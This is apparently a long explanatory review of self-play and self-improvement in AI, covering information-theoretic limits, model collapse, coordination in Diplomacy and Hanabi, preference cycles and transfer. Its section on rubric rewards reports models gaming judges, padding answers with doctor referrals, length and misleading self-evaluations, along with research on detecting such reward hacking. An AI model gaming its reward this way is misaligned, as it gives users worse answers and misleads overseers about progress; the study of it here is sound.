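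Training the proposer automates some of the work of improving a model, because the proposer chooses what the solver practises. In Tool-R0, the 1.5B model reached 47.8 per cent with a proposer that learned and 41.7 per cent with one that did not. Training the proposer goes slightly beyond AlphaGo Zero, where the rules for generating practice games were fixed. But the proposer learns from a reward that people designed, and it cannot change that reward when the reward starts to lead to bad problems.

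In Self-Guided Self-Play, people set the standards that the guide used to judge problems. Bailey and colleagues did a long trial run, read the problems it produced, noted their flaws and rewrote the guide's instructions to mark such problems down. The guide then applied these standards by itself for 200 rounds. The researchers also withheld reward from any proof that used a particular Lean command, because the solver often got stuck in infinite loops with it.

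People also chose the 3,323 target problems before training began, and the proposer only wrote intermediate problems leading towards them. When the proposer was instead asked for interesting theorems from any area of mathematics, it produced many problems that were difficult for the solver, but after training on them the solver solved no more of the targets than it did without a proposer.

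## Can a closed loop produce knowledge it did not start with?

R-Zero and Self-Guided Self-Play both levelled off, possibly because they ran out of new things to learn. An argument from information theory implies that a system fed only its own outputs never had anything new to learn. AlphaGo Zero is a counterexample, but the argument holds for some kinds of knowledge.

### The objection from information theory

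Suppose someone flips a bent coin ten times and writes down the results. No calculation on the list will reveal more about the coin than the ten flips did. The data-processing inequality generalizes this. If M is some fact about the world, X is data that depends on M, and Y is the result of a calculation on X alone, then I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; X). I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another.

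A model that trains on its own output seems to be in the same position. The first model is trained on human text and generates new text, which is then used to train its successor. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in LLMs*, concludes that each generation can hold no more knowledge about the world than the one before.

A similar limit applies to Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Running a program f on an input x cannot produce anything much more complex than the two together, because "run f on x" already describes the result. By this measure, a trained AlphaZero network contains little beyond the rules of chess and a short training program, even though it takes up megabytes and plays better than any human.

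### What computation adds

*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) traces the puzzle to both measures' assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out perfect chess from the rules, so AlphaZero's games would teach it nothing. For an observer with limited compute, having the rules is very different from having the results of thousands of processor-hours spent exploring them. Self-play works out consequences of the rules and stores them in a form that is quick to use.

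Finzi and colleagues measure what a limited observer can learn with a quantity they call epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". Among all the prediction programs P that run within a given compute limit, they look for the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

The first term is the length of the program. The second is the average length of the extra information needed to reproduce the data X, given the program's predictions. When the sum of the two is smallest, the program's length is the epiplexity, or learnable structure, and the second term is whatever still looks random to that observer. For example, a list of random passwords is very random but has almost no structure.

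The researchers tested this on cellular automata. Each automaton was a row of 64 cells that could be on or off. A fixed rule set each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers applied the rule 48 times and trained language models to predict the final row from the first.

| Rule | Behaviour | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Periodic | The model soon predicted it perfectly, with little to learn |
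| 30 | Apparently random | The model made no progress |
| 54 | Complex but partly predictable | The model kept improving with more compute |

The three rules are equally simple and take the same compute to run, but only rule 54 produced much that a model could learn. Computation can therefore create learnable information, but extra computation doesn't guarantee it. A proposer can fail in the same way by writing problems that are either trivial, like rule 15's output, or hopelessly hard, like rule 30's.

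This reply works for consequences of what the system already has, but not for facts that can't be calculated from it. AlphaZero could work out how to win with an extra rook, but not who won the 1972 world championship. This limit hardly matters in chess, because the rules define everything that affects who wins.

### Schaul's three conditions

Schaul (2024), in *Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games*, asks what an agent needs in order to keep learning in a closed system. An outside observer judges the agent's performance but cannot pass anything back, so the system needs its own reward as a substitute for the observer's judgement. Schaul, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives three conditions:

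- Feedback has to be informative, and it has to stay aligned with what the observer wants.
- The agent's self-generated experience has to cover everything the observer cares about.
- The agent needs enough capacity, meaning memory and compute.

Go easily meets the feedback condition, since the rules determine the winner. More compute and larger networks have kept improving Go programs, so capacity depends mostly on the resources available. Coverage is harder to guarantee. For example, KataGo's self-play almost never reached positions with a ring of stones under attack, and exact feedback couldn't correct mistakes in positions that the program never played. Schaul makes the general point that an agent may never try good behaviour, even if the feedback always ranks it above bad behaviour.

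For open-ended language tasks, feedback is the main obstacle. Schaul considers the usual kinds and finds none sufficient. Next-word prediction ties a model to real text, but it is a poor guide to what users want and cannot lead beyond the training data. Human ratings are aligned by definition, but a system that relies on them is no longer closed. Using a reward model trained on those ratings closes the system again, but the agent can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. Coverage is broad at first, because a language model is trained on much of the internet, but the model's outputs may narrow as it trains on them. Schaul expects capacity to be a temporary problem if compute keeps growing.

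Mathematics is an easier case because, as Schaul notes, it avoids most of the difficulty with feedback. His hypothetical example is a closed system that contains an agent, the proof checker Lean and a list of unproved statements. The agent earns a point for each new proof and can store its own lemmas (intermediate results) for later use. As useful lemmas accumulate, proofs that were out of reach become possible, and the system eventually proves the Riemann hypothesis.

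For language in general, Schaul proposes many narrow "language games", each with its own scoring rule, and a further critic that decides which games are worth playing. Judging whether a game has helped after the agent has played it for a while may well be easier than judging every answer. But the critic's judgement must still stay aligned with the observer's, and Schaul offers no experiments showing that it would.

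### Sharpening what a model half knows

Language models sometimes improve without outside feedback. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, accept that this process cannot create information. They explain the improvement as sharpening, which makes knowledge already in the model easier to access.

Suppose a model begins its answer to a question with "Yes" 60 per cent of the time and with "No" 40 per cent of the time. After "Yes" it continues in one of three equally likely ways, so each of those complete answers has a probability of 20 per cent. After "No" it nearly always gives the same explanation, so that answer has a probability of 36 per cent. If the model picks the most likely word at each step, it starts with "Yes" and misses the most likely complete answer. Finding the most likely complete answer can be extremely hard when there are many words,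 but computing the probability of a given answer is easy.

Huang, Block and colleagues had seven models write 50 answers to each question in six sets of tasks and kept the answer the model rated most likely. This method, called sharpening, often beat choosing the likeliest next word at each step. They then trained some of the models on the selected answers, and much of the benefit carried over when those models gave only one answer. AlphaGo Zero also trains its network on the results of its own search, but it learns from who won each game as well. Sharpening uses only the model's own confidence, so it makes a confidently wrong model more confident in its error.

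Selecting from samples also requires the original model to produce good answers often enough. If it gives the right answer once in 1,000 attempts, a set of 50 attempts will include it only about 5 per cent of the time. Huang, Block and colleagues proved that this limit applies to training on selected samples, but that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can overcome it.

### The generation–verification gap

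*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how much a model could gain by checking its own work. Each model wrote 128 answers to every question, judged them, and discarded those it rated poorly. The generation–verification gap is the accuracy of the remaining answers minus the accuracy of the original set.

Suppose a model answers correctly 40 per cent of the time and, when judging its own answers, accepts 90 per cent of the right ones and 30 per cent of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers it keeps 36 right and 18 wrong, so 67 per cent of the kept answers are right, and the gap between that and its original accuracy is 27 points. If it accepted 60 per cent of both kinds, it would keep 24 right and 36 wrong. The accuracy would still be 40 per cent and the gap would be zero, however many answers it wrote.

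The model then trains on the answers it kept. If training brings it to within ε of their accuracy, its gain is within ε of the gap, so the judge's accuracy caps the gain from each round. Song and colleagues saw two models exceed the cap in the first round, but only because they had learned to write their answers in the required format.

The cap falls as training continues, because the remaining wrong answers are the ones the judge cannot detect. On school mathematics problems, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly in a model with 72 billion parameters as in one with 7 billion. After several rounds, the models did better when given a few attempts at each question but worse when given many, which suggests that they no longer produced some rare correct answers.

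The gap also varied by task. On trivia questions it stayed below one percentage point, even for a model that got 41 per cent of them right. A model that has never learned a fact usually can't recognise it either, so trivia is close to the case described by the information-theoretic objection. On 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles, filtering raised the accuracy of Qwen-2 72B from 9 to 26 per cent, but the smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing. A few lines of code can check a Sudoku perfectly, but checking helps a model only if it can do the check itself or call a program that can.

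### Learnable information in self-play

Even an exact verifier cannot help if the problems contain nothing new. In *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that self-play can keep improving a model only if each round's data contain more learnable information than the previous round's.

Researchers estimated epiplexity for the Python tasks used in Absolute Zero, in which a model has to supply a missing program, input or output. They trained an observer model on the tasks and compared how hard each piece of text was to predict when the model first encountered it and after training. The sum of these differences approximates how much the observer had to learn.

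In the first experiment, stronger proposers wrote tasks with more learnable information. Tasks that involved finding a program from examples had much more of it than tasks that involved finding an input or an output. As the solver got larger, learnable information first rose and then fell, which Liu, Qi and colleagues attribute to large models memorising the tasks instead of learning their structure. In the second experiment, over repeated rounds of self-play, learnable information fluctuated widely instead of rising, the solver got worse, and the proposer's problems narrowed to a few patterns.

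These results fit their argument but don't establish it. The experiments were small and included no successful long run, so they can't show whether learnable information rises when self-play works. Liu, Qi and colleagues also concede that epiplexity is a new measure and that learnable structure may be useless for the task.

They propose three remedies:

- Use the solver's improvements to update the proposer and verifier.
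- Give the model more parameters or more thinking time as the data get richer.
- Have the proposer look for outside documents to build problems from.

The last of these gives up on a closed loop, which they regard as bounded by the information already in it.

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* uses a simpler measure. After each round, it trains a small language model on that round's questions and answers, then checks how much harder the next round's text is for the model to predict. In a 15-round run of R-Zero, the difference fell to zero in round 3. Accuracy peaked in round 4, and a lasting decline began around round 9. Four common warning signs, including the variety of the outputs, gave no clear signal. The measure therefore gave a useful warning in this run, but it detects novelty rather than value, so a proposer that began writing random nonsense would also score highly.

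### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

If self-improvement only sharpens a model's existing abilities, reinforcement learning should make the model more reliable without letting it solve new problems. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines training as improving efficiency if the model more often solves problems that the original, or base, model could already solve, and as expanding capability if it solves a problem that the base model could not solve in any number of attempts.

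Taken literally, the second definition is almost impossible to satisfy. A language model normally gives every text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts the base model could solve anything. In practice researchers stop at a fixed number of attempts, and the answer can depend on that number.

Evidence for sharpening comes mainly from mathematics. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier finding that standard training often improves the first attempt while leaving performance over many attempts unchanged or worse. This is probably because a model learns nothing from problems it never solves, as in self-play. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) cites evidence that base models can already backtrack and check their work. In one cited study, starting the answer with a cue such as "Alright" recovered much of the gain from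 reinforcement learning.

*What Broke & Why* (November 2026) reported that training Qwen3-14B raised its pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. It concluded that reinforcement learning sharpens a model's existing abilities and does not expand them. The drop is weak evidence for such a general claim, since the two figures would fit solving 20 and then 19 problems out of 30.

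The evidence that training can expand a model's abilities comes mostly from studies with richer feedback or longer tasks. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a small model had about a 0.5 per cent chance of producing a particular film quotation. Rewarding only complete success failed, but rewarding partial progress raised the rate to nearly 50 per cent. This was a large practical gain, but the original model would have produced the quotation at least once in 256 attempts about 72 per cent of the time, so by that standard it already had the ability. The partial rewards also had to come from someone who knew the quotation.

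*KARL* (2026) describes a search agent that, after three rounds of training, did better with two attempts than its base model did with 16. This alone doesn't demonstrate a new ability, because an agent that had only become eight times as efficient could produce much the same result. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (November 2026) provides stronger evidence. In tasks where an agent acts over several turns, trained models stayed ahead of their base models as the number of attempts increased. This held for three training algorithms and several kinds of model. Such tasks may differ from mathematics problems because the environment responds to each action, which gives the agent information it did not produce itself.

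The dispute remains open, but the two sides are partly studying different kinds of training. Rewarding only the final answer to a mathematics problem seems mostly to make a model more reliable at what it could already do, while partial rewards and interactive tasks can teach it new skills.

Sharpening can also produce something close to a new ability. Suppose a problem takes five steps, and a model gets each one right 10 per cent of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 100,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training on easier problems raises each step to 90 per cent, the model solves the whole problem 59 per cent of the time. Training taught the model no new steps, but it now usually solves a problem it almost never solved before. Self-play that builds up from easier problems could work this way.

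### Model collapse

A model that trains on its own outputs tends to get worse if nothing checks them. *RAG Collapse* (2026) explains why with a fair die. Someone rolls it ten times, never gets a 2, and makes a new die whose probabilities match those ten rolls. The new die can never show a 2, nor can any later die made the same way. At least one face is missing from the first ten rolls about 73 per cent of the time. The chance that two rolls of the same die differ starts at 83 per cent and shrinks by a tenth per generation on average, so after ten generations it averages about 29 per cent.

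Shumailov and colleagues (2024) showed that language models trained on their own text lose variety in a similar way, and that the text eventually stops resembling the original data, which researchers call model collapse. Many of the early experiments used small models, so Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, tested for collapse in the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo-2, a capable open model. In each of three rounds, the model wrote a billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then trained on them. It started each text either from nothing or from the first 3 or 64 tokens of a real document.

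| Model | Average score at the start | After three rounds, no prompt | After three rounds, 3-token prompt | After three rounds, 64-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 59.9 | 58.6 | 58.4 | 59.0 |
| 13B | 65.3 | 63.6 | 63.1 | 63.6 |

Every variant got worse, both on these tests and at predicting its original training text. Filtering the generated text did not help, whether the filter kept only text that the model found easy, moderately hard or hard to predict. When Nakamura and colleagues instead trained the models on a billion tokens of real text from a different collection, the 7B model's average score rose and the 13B model's stayed the same. This suggests that the generated text, rather than the training settings, caused the decline.

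The losses over three rounds were only 0.9 to 2.2 points, a slow decline rather than a collapse. Measured diversity had no consistent relation to the scores, so it doesn't seem to explain the decline either. The quality of the text did fall. When GPT-4o compared the 7B model's unprompted text with the original training text, it rated the model's text better 11 per cent of the time in the first round and 1 per cent in the third.

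Nakamura and colleagues conclude that the gains in successful self-improvement come from pipelines that people designed, which bring in intelligence from outside. Their experiment supports part of this by showing that repetition alone does not improve a model. However, it included no check on whether the text was true or useful, so it provides little evidence about systems with a verifier.

### What the collapse proofs assume

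Zenil argues that collapse is unavoidable for any language model that comes to rely on its own output. In his setup, a share α of each round's training data comes from the real world and the rest from the current model. If P is the true data distribution and Q is the current model's, the next model learns from αP + (1 − α)Q.

When α is zero, Zenil's theorems predict that variety shrinks, as with the die, and that the model's average output wanders at random, because nothing corrects the accumulating errors. He extends the second result to cases where α falls towards zero over time. The theorems rest on four assumptions:

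1. The new model tries to imitate its training data. No reward favours some outputs over others.
2. Each round uses a limited sample, so copying errors never disappear.
3. The share of outside data goes to zero. With a constant share and a model that can fit any distribution exactly, Zenil proves the opposite, that the model converges on the truth. If α is 0.1, for example, the true distribution makes up 88 per cent of the model's after 20 rounds.
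4. No reliable verdict comes from outside the model.

The third assumption is easy to avoid. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (2025) cites several studies in which researchers added generated text to the original human text instead of replacing it. Errors then stayed bounded and the models did not collapse.

A reliable verifier breaks the first and fourth assumptions. The new model no longer copies everything the old one wrote, because training favours outputs that passed the check. The data-processing inequality also no longer applies in its simple form, because the new model depends on the verifier's verdicts as well as the old model. Mistakes the verifier catches no longer build up from round to round. Zenil accepts this for AlphaZero and exempts any system whose ground truth is built into a formal environment that a computer can run.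 That exemption also covers Lean proofs and many programming tasks.

Lin's programming experiment showed that a verifier does not necessarily preserve variety. A verifier's verdicts also carry little information when success is rare. If the model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, each verdict carries about 0.01 bits, compared with one bit if the model succeeds half the time.

Zenil thinks that no perfect verifier exists for open-ended language and reasoning, and that a model will exploit an imperfect one. He concludes from this that an intelligence explosion is not near unless AI systems also learn to build explicit symbolic models of how things work. The theorems don't support a conclusion that broad. He treats autonomous self-improvement as requiring the share of outside data to shrink toward zero, but an AI system that ran its own laboratory experiments could do without human text and still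 receive new data from the world in every round.

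## Does self-play work when there is no clear winner?

A computer can exactly check the result of a Go game, a Lean proof or a short Python program. Most other work has no such check, and much of it involves cooperating with people instead of beating them. In cooperative tasks, an agent trained by self-play may learn to cooperate only with copies of itself. When a judge is used in place of rules, training can reward whatever the judge happens to favor.

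### Two equally good conventions

In a balanced two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average to any opponent. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) note in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that self-play can in principle solve any finite game of this kind, given enough compute and memory. When players have to cooperate, self-play does not guarantee good play with people, even with infinite compute, because there may be very many ways to cooperate and people may use only a few of them. For example, agents that developed a language through self-play would almost certainly not end up speaking English.

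For example, suppose two cars meet on a narrow road. If both keep left or both keep right, each driver scores 1, and otherwise both score 0. An agent that keeps left with probability p is trained against a copy of itself, so keeping left scores p on average and keeping right scores 1 − p. If p starts at 0.51, left is slightly better, so training pushes p up to 1. If p starts at 0.49, training pushes it down to 0. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria. The agents trained from these two starting points each get a perfect score in self-play, but they score 0 when they meet each other.

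More training would not help, because neither agent ever sees a mistake to learn from. Training with saved earlier versions would not help either, since they all favour the same side. Realistic tasks involve many such choices. With ten independent ones, two separately trained agents would agree on all of them in only one of 1,024 pairings on average.

### Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Everyone moves at the same time, and a player usually needs another player's support to make progress. The support order has to match the attack exactly, so two willing allies can still fail if they expect different attacks. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

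*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent called DORA that was trained without any human data. In a two-player version of the game, DORA averaged 87 per cent against top human players over 26 games, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck. The results were different in the seven-player game, for which the table shows the average score of one agent playing against six copies of another. Equally good players would average 14.3 per cent.

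| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| SearchBot, which learned from human games | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| Second DORA | First DORA | 3.2% |

The last two rows are the clearest evidence of clashing conventions. The two DORAs came from the same method with different random seeds, so a difference in skill can't explain why each did badly among copies of the other. But having more than two players doesn't always cause this problem. Self-play had already produced superhuman programs for six-player poker, where players need to coordinate much less.

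The 2022 system, Diplodocus, kept its play close to human habits throughout training. It first learned an imitation policy, τ, from human games. In self-play, each simulated player tried to maximise its expected score minus λ·D(π‖τ), where D measures how far its own policy π departs from τ, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose people choose move A 90 per cent of the time and move B 10 per cent, but B is worth 0.1 more. The best compromise is to play B about 23 per cent of the time if λ is 0.1, and almost always if λ is 0.01. Diplodocus assumed that the other players had a range of λ values, most of them larger than its own, so it expected them to make fairly human moves while it played for score.

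In a tournament of 200 games, each with one AI agent and six people, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third by Elo among the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA ranked 32nd, with an average score of 13 per cent. The margins of error were wide, and Bakhtin and colleagues do not claim that Diplodocus is better than the best humans. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the gap between Diplodocus and DORA.

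Starting from human data was not enough. Agents that began with a human-like policy but trained without the penalty drifted away from human moves and did far worse than Diplodocus against human-style opponents. Human games gave AlphaStar strong strategies to start from. In Diplomacy, they also show which of several workable conventions people follow, something that can't be calculated from the rules.

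### Cooperating with strangers

Some researchers have tried to make self-play agents cooperate with strangers without using human data. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates one approach with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn its value only if their choices match. Nine levers are worth 1 and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play settles on one of the nine, because a copy of the agent will always choose the same lever. A separately trained partner matches that choice only one time in nine, for an average of 0.11. Strangers do much better with the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can both single out.

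Other-Play finds such choices by relabelling the game at random for each player during training. It shuffles the nine equal levers every episode, so an agent cannot form a private agreement about any of them. This method does not help the two cars, because swapping left and right at random makes every policy score one half on average. The cars can only coordinate using outside information, such as the local law.

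Hu and colleagues tested Other-Play in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players can see everyone's cards except their own and give each other a limited number of hints. Standard self-play agents averaged 23.97 with their training partners but only 2.52 with separately trained ones. One agent used a hint about one colour to mean "discard your first card", while its new partner took it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play shuffled the five colours, which raised the average score with separately trained partners to 15.32 and hardly changed the score with training partners. Adding another training task raised the score with separately trained partners to 22.07.

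Twenty members of a board game club then averaged 15.75 points playing with the best Other-Play agent and 9.15 with a strong self-play agent. Both averages were far below what the agents scored among themselves.

Other-Play needs to know a game's symmetries in advance, and finding them can be very hard. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi* (2022), Cui, Hu and colleagues avoided the problem by training a ladder of agents, each learning to play with the one below it. Hu and colleagues had tried this without success, but Cui and colleagues got competitive results by training all the levels at the same time. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) describes a version of Other-Play that learns the symmetries, including some that go beyond relabelling. These methods remove arbitrary conventions that strangers could not guess, but they cannot supply the ones that people already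 share, such as a language.

### How preferences can go in circles

Training a language model to write essays or give advice usually relies on preferences. A person or a language model picks the better of two answers. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a reward model to these choices. The reward model gives each answer a single score, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score higher.

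A single score cannot always represent what a group prefers. Suppose three judges rank three answers:

| Judge | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each judge is consistent, but the majority's preferences form a loop, called a Condorcet cycle. A model that keeps looking for an answer the majority prefers to its last one would cycle through the same answers endlessly, as in the disc game, even though no judge has made a mistake.

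Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that a reward model can represent majority preferences only if they contain no such cycle. They also proved that, under a common model of how people rank things, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of answers grows. The second result is weak evidence of how often training would run into a cycle. If three judges ranked answers completely at random, any given set of three answers would form a cycle only one time in 18, but 30 answers contain 4,060 sets of three, so at least one cycle is nearly inevitable.

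Different standards can produce cycles, just as different people's preferences can. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, speed and output length as voters on which language model is better. It found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a widely used knowledge test. According to *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026), an apparent cycle in a single model's preferences can also arise because the model switches between several rankings, each of which is consistent.

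### Cycles among language-model judges

Since 2025, several teams have measured how often language models produce cycles when they act as judges. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the verdicts. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among three models' answers were inconsistent on 4.0 to 8.5 per cent of prompts, depending on which models it compared, while GPT-3.5-Turbo's were inconsistent on 21 to 23 per cent. When they combined GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the prompts, they found no cycles among the 20 models. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) found cycles in 4.7 per cent of GPT-4o's judgements of long answers, 12.2 per cent of Llama-4's and 15.3 per cent of Gemini-2.5's.

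Later studies suggest that most of these inconsistencies are close calls rather than real cycles. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, had six judges compare school texts and student essays, and counted a pair as a tie if the verdict changed with the order of the two texts. No judge then produced a cycle on either set of texts. The most common inconsistency was that A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C. This may be reasonable, since two differences that are each too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

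Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, required judges to choose between two summaries every time. Between 24 and 53 per cent of verdicts flipped when the summaries swapped places, depending on the judge and the layout of the prompt. After the researchers excluded these verdicts, at most 1.7 per cent of the remaining sets of three summaries formed a cycle, although in the worst cases fewer than a quarter of the sets remained.

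Cycles therefore look like a minor problem for today's judges, at least on ordinary texts, and bias is a bigger one. In the same study, the longer summary won 74 per cent of comparisons, but 57 per cent when every summary had to be about a tenth of the article's length. A judge that always preferred the longer text would never produce a cycle, but self-play with that judge would steadily make answers longer, and the extra length would be measured as progress.

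### A Nash equilibrium of preferences

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proposes a training method that allows for cyclic preferences. Instead of a reward model, it uses a preference model, which takes two answers and predicts the probability that people would prefer the first. Two language models play a game in which the one that writes the preferred answer wins. Their chances of winning always add up to 1, so this is in effect a two-player zero-sum game, and the guarantee applies again. At the equilibrium, a model wins at least half the time against any other, according to the preference model. With the three judges above, the equilibrium is to give each of A, B and C a third of the time.

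Liu, Long and colleagues proved that the equilibrium mixes several answers exactly when no single answer beats each of the others by a majority. Training on a single score tends to settle on one answer unless something prevents this, so the Nash approach could preserve more of what minorities prefer.

In practice the method changes a good deal. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, re-implemented a version called Direct Nash Optimization, using runs from 2024. In each of three rounds, an 8B Llama model wrote several answers to each prompt. GPT-4o rated these and an answer of its own, and the Llama model trained on pairs of answers with clearly different ratings. Llama's length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7 to 45.3 per cent.

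This was a large gain, but it's weak evidence for the Nash idea. A rating that doesn't depend on the competing answer cannot represent a cycle, and Tsai and colleagues say that the practical version does not inherit the theory's guarantees. The loop was also not closed, because GPT-4o supplied reference answers, and leaving them out lowered the result substantially. GPT-4o was the final judge too, so the Llama model may partly have learned to produce what GPT-4o rates highly. This probably doesn't explain the whole gain, because 62 per cent of it remained when a larger Llama model did the rating and supplied the answers instead. The benchmark is also easy to game. Tsai and colleagues cite a program that scored 86.5 per cent by giving the same specially written reply to every prompt.

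*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a preference model with separate transitive and cyclic parts, based on Balduzzi and colleagues' decomposition. On one base model, it improved preference prediction by 1.23 per cent. A small improvement is roughly what one would expect if real cycles are rare.

### Rubrics as a substitute for exact checks

A more common approach is to give the judge a rubric, a list of specific criteria for each question. The judge decides whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that it meets:

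r = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and sₖ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 otherwise. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an exact check is the special case with one criterion, "the answer is correct". Rubrics extend the same kind of training to questions with no single right answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a study that used exact checks for problems with definite answers and rubrics for open-ended ones. The combination worked better than either alone.

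So training can work without an exact verifier, at least for a while. Tsai and colleagues' model improved over three rounds and J-Zero over at least ten, compared with 200 for Self-Guided Self-Play, which used Lean as an exact verifier. Rounds differ in size between systems, but none of these studies shows a comparably long run with a rubric or a learned judge.

Further training can make the answers worse while the reward keeps rising. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes a case from Mahmoud and colleagues. The judge with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8 per cent of prompts, but judges without the rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4 per cent. The trained model's answers were more complete, but wordier and less accurate.

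The rubrics made this easy, because about 90 per cent of their weight went to things an answer should include, such as a particular medical fact. An answer that included every required item could score up to 0.9 even if it broke every rule about what to leave out. Some criteria rewarded advice to see a doctor, which a model can add to any answer without any reasoning about safety. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites another trick, in which models misled the judge by writing long evaluations of their own answers.

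Researchers are now trying to find out when gaming begins. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a judge known biases to see when the model started to exploit them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a test that does not require knowing the bias. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge from a different model family grades the same answers as the training judge. If the training judge's scores rise further and further above the stronger judge's, the model is probably learning to game the training judge.

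Rubric Dropout also leaves out some criteria at random at each step, so the rubric varies during training. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a complementary approach that repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts. However, the two-judge test would miss any weakness that both judges share. If both score confident errors highly, both scores will rise as the model makes more of them, just as KataGo's rating rose despite its blind spot.

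## Do skills learned by self-play carry over to other domains?

Self-play works best where results can be checked exactly, as in games, proofs and short programs. If the skills learned there carried over to other work, which researchers call transfer, it would matter much less that results in that other work can't be checked exactly. Without transfer, self-play improves a system only in the domains where it trains.

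AlphaZero's learning method worked for Go, chess and shogi, but each game had its own network, trained from scratch, so the experiment could not show whether skill at one game carries over to another. A chess network could not have made a move in Go, because its outputs stand for chess moves.

### Hundreds of thousands of games

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, point out that game-playing agents can often play only the games they trained on, and may fail completely if the goal changes. At DeepMind, they tried to solve this by training agents on 700,000 games in XLand, a simulated 3D environment where up to three players move around, carry objects and get in one another's way.

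A program generates each XLand task by combining a landscape, some objects, the other players and a goal for each player. Goals are built from simple relations, such as being near, on, holding or seeing something, joined by "and" and "or". In hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the other, and the other's goal is to stay out of sight. A harder goal might be to either hold a purple sphere near a yellow one or stand near a yellow sphere with an opponent in view. A player earns one point for every time step in which its goal is met, and a task lasts 900 steps, or two minutes.

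Reinforcement learning on a fixed range of tasks did not produce a generally capable agent. Stooke and colleagues therefore had the system keep adjusting the tasks to suit the agents' current ability. They trained a population of agents together. Each generation started by imitating the previous one, and its agents joined the pool of opponents and partners. Scores in different games are not comparable, so the researchers rescaled them for each task and tracked the full distribution instead of the average. An agent that does very well in most games but scores zero in a fifth of them can have a good average, but its 10th percentile is zero.

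The final agent scored in every held-out test task that a human could solve, including versions of hide and seek and Capture the Flag unlike anything in its training. This is a low bar, because an agent scores if its goal holds for just one step out of 900. The fine-tuning results are better evidence of transfer. After 100 million more steps of training on a new task, which took about 30 minutes, the agent could improve drastically, while a network trained from scratch often failed completely. Earlier learning made later learning easier, as compounding improvement requires, but only within XLand.

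People set the limits of XLand when they designed its physics, its landscape pieces, the players' two gadgets, the three colours and four shapes of object, and the list of relations. Capture the Flag was new to the agent, but its parts were familiar, since a player won by getting certain cubes onto a certain floor. An agent that played more XLand games would get better at this kind of task, but it would not learn to write a program or prove a theorem.

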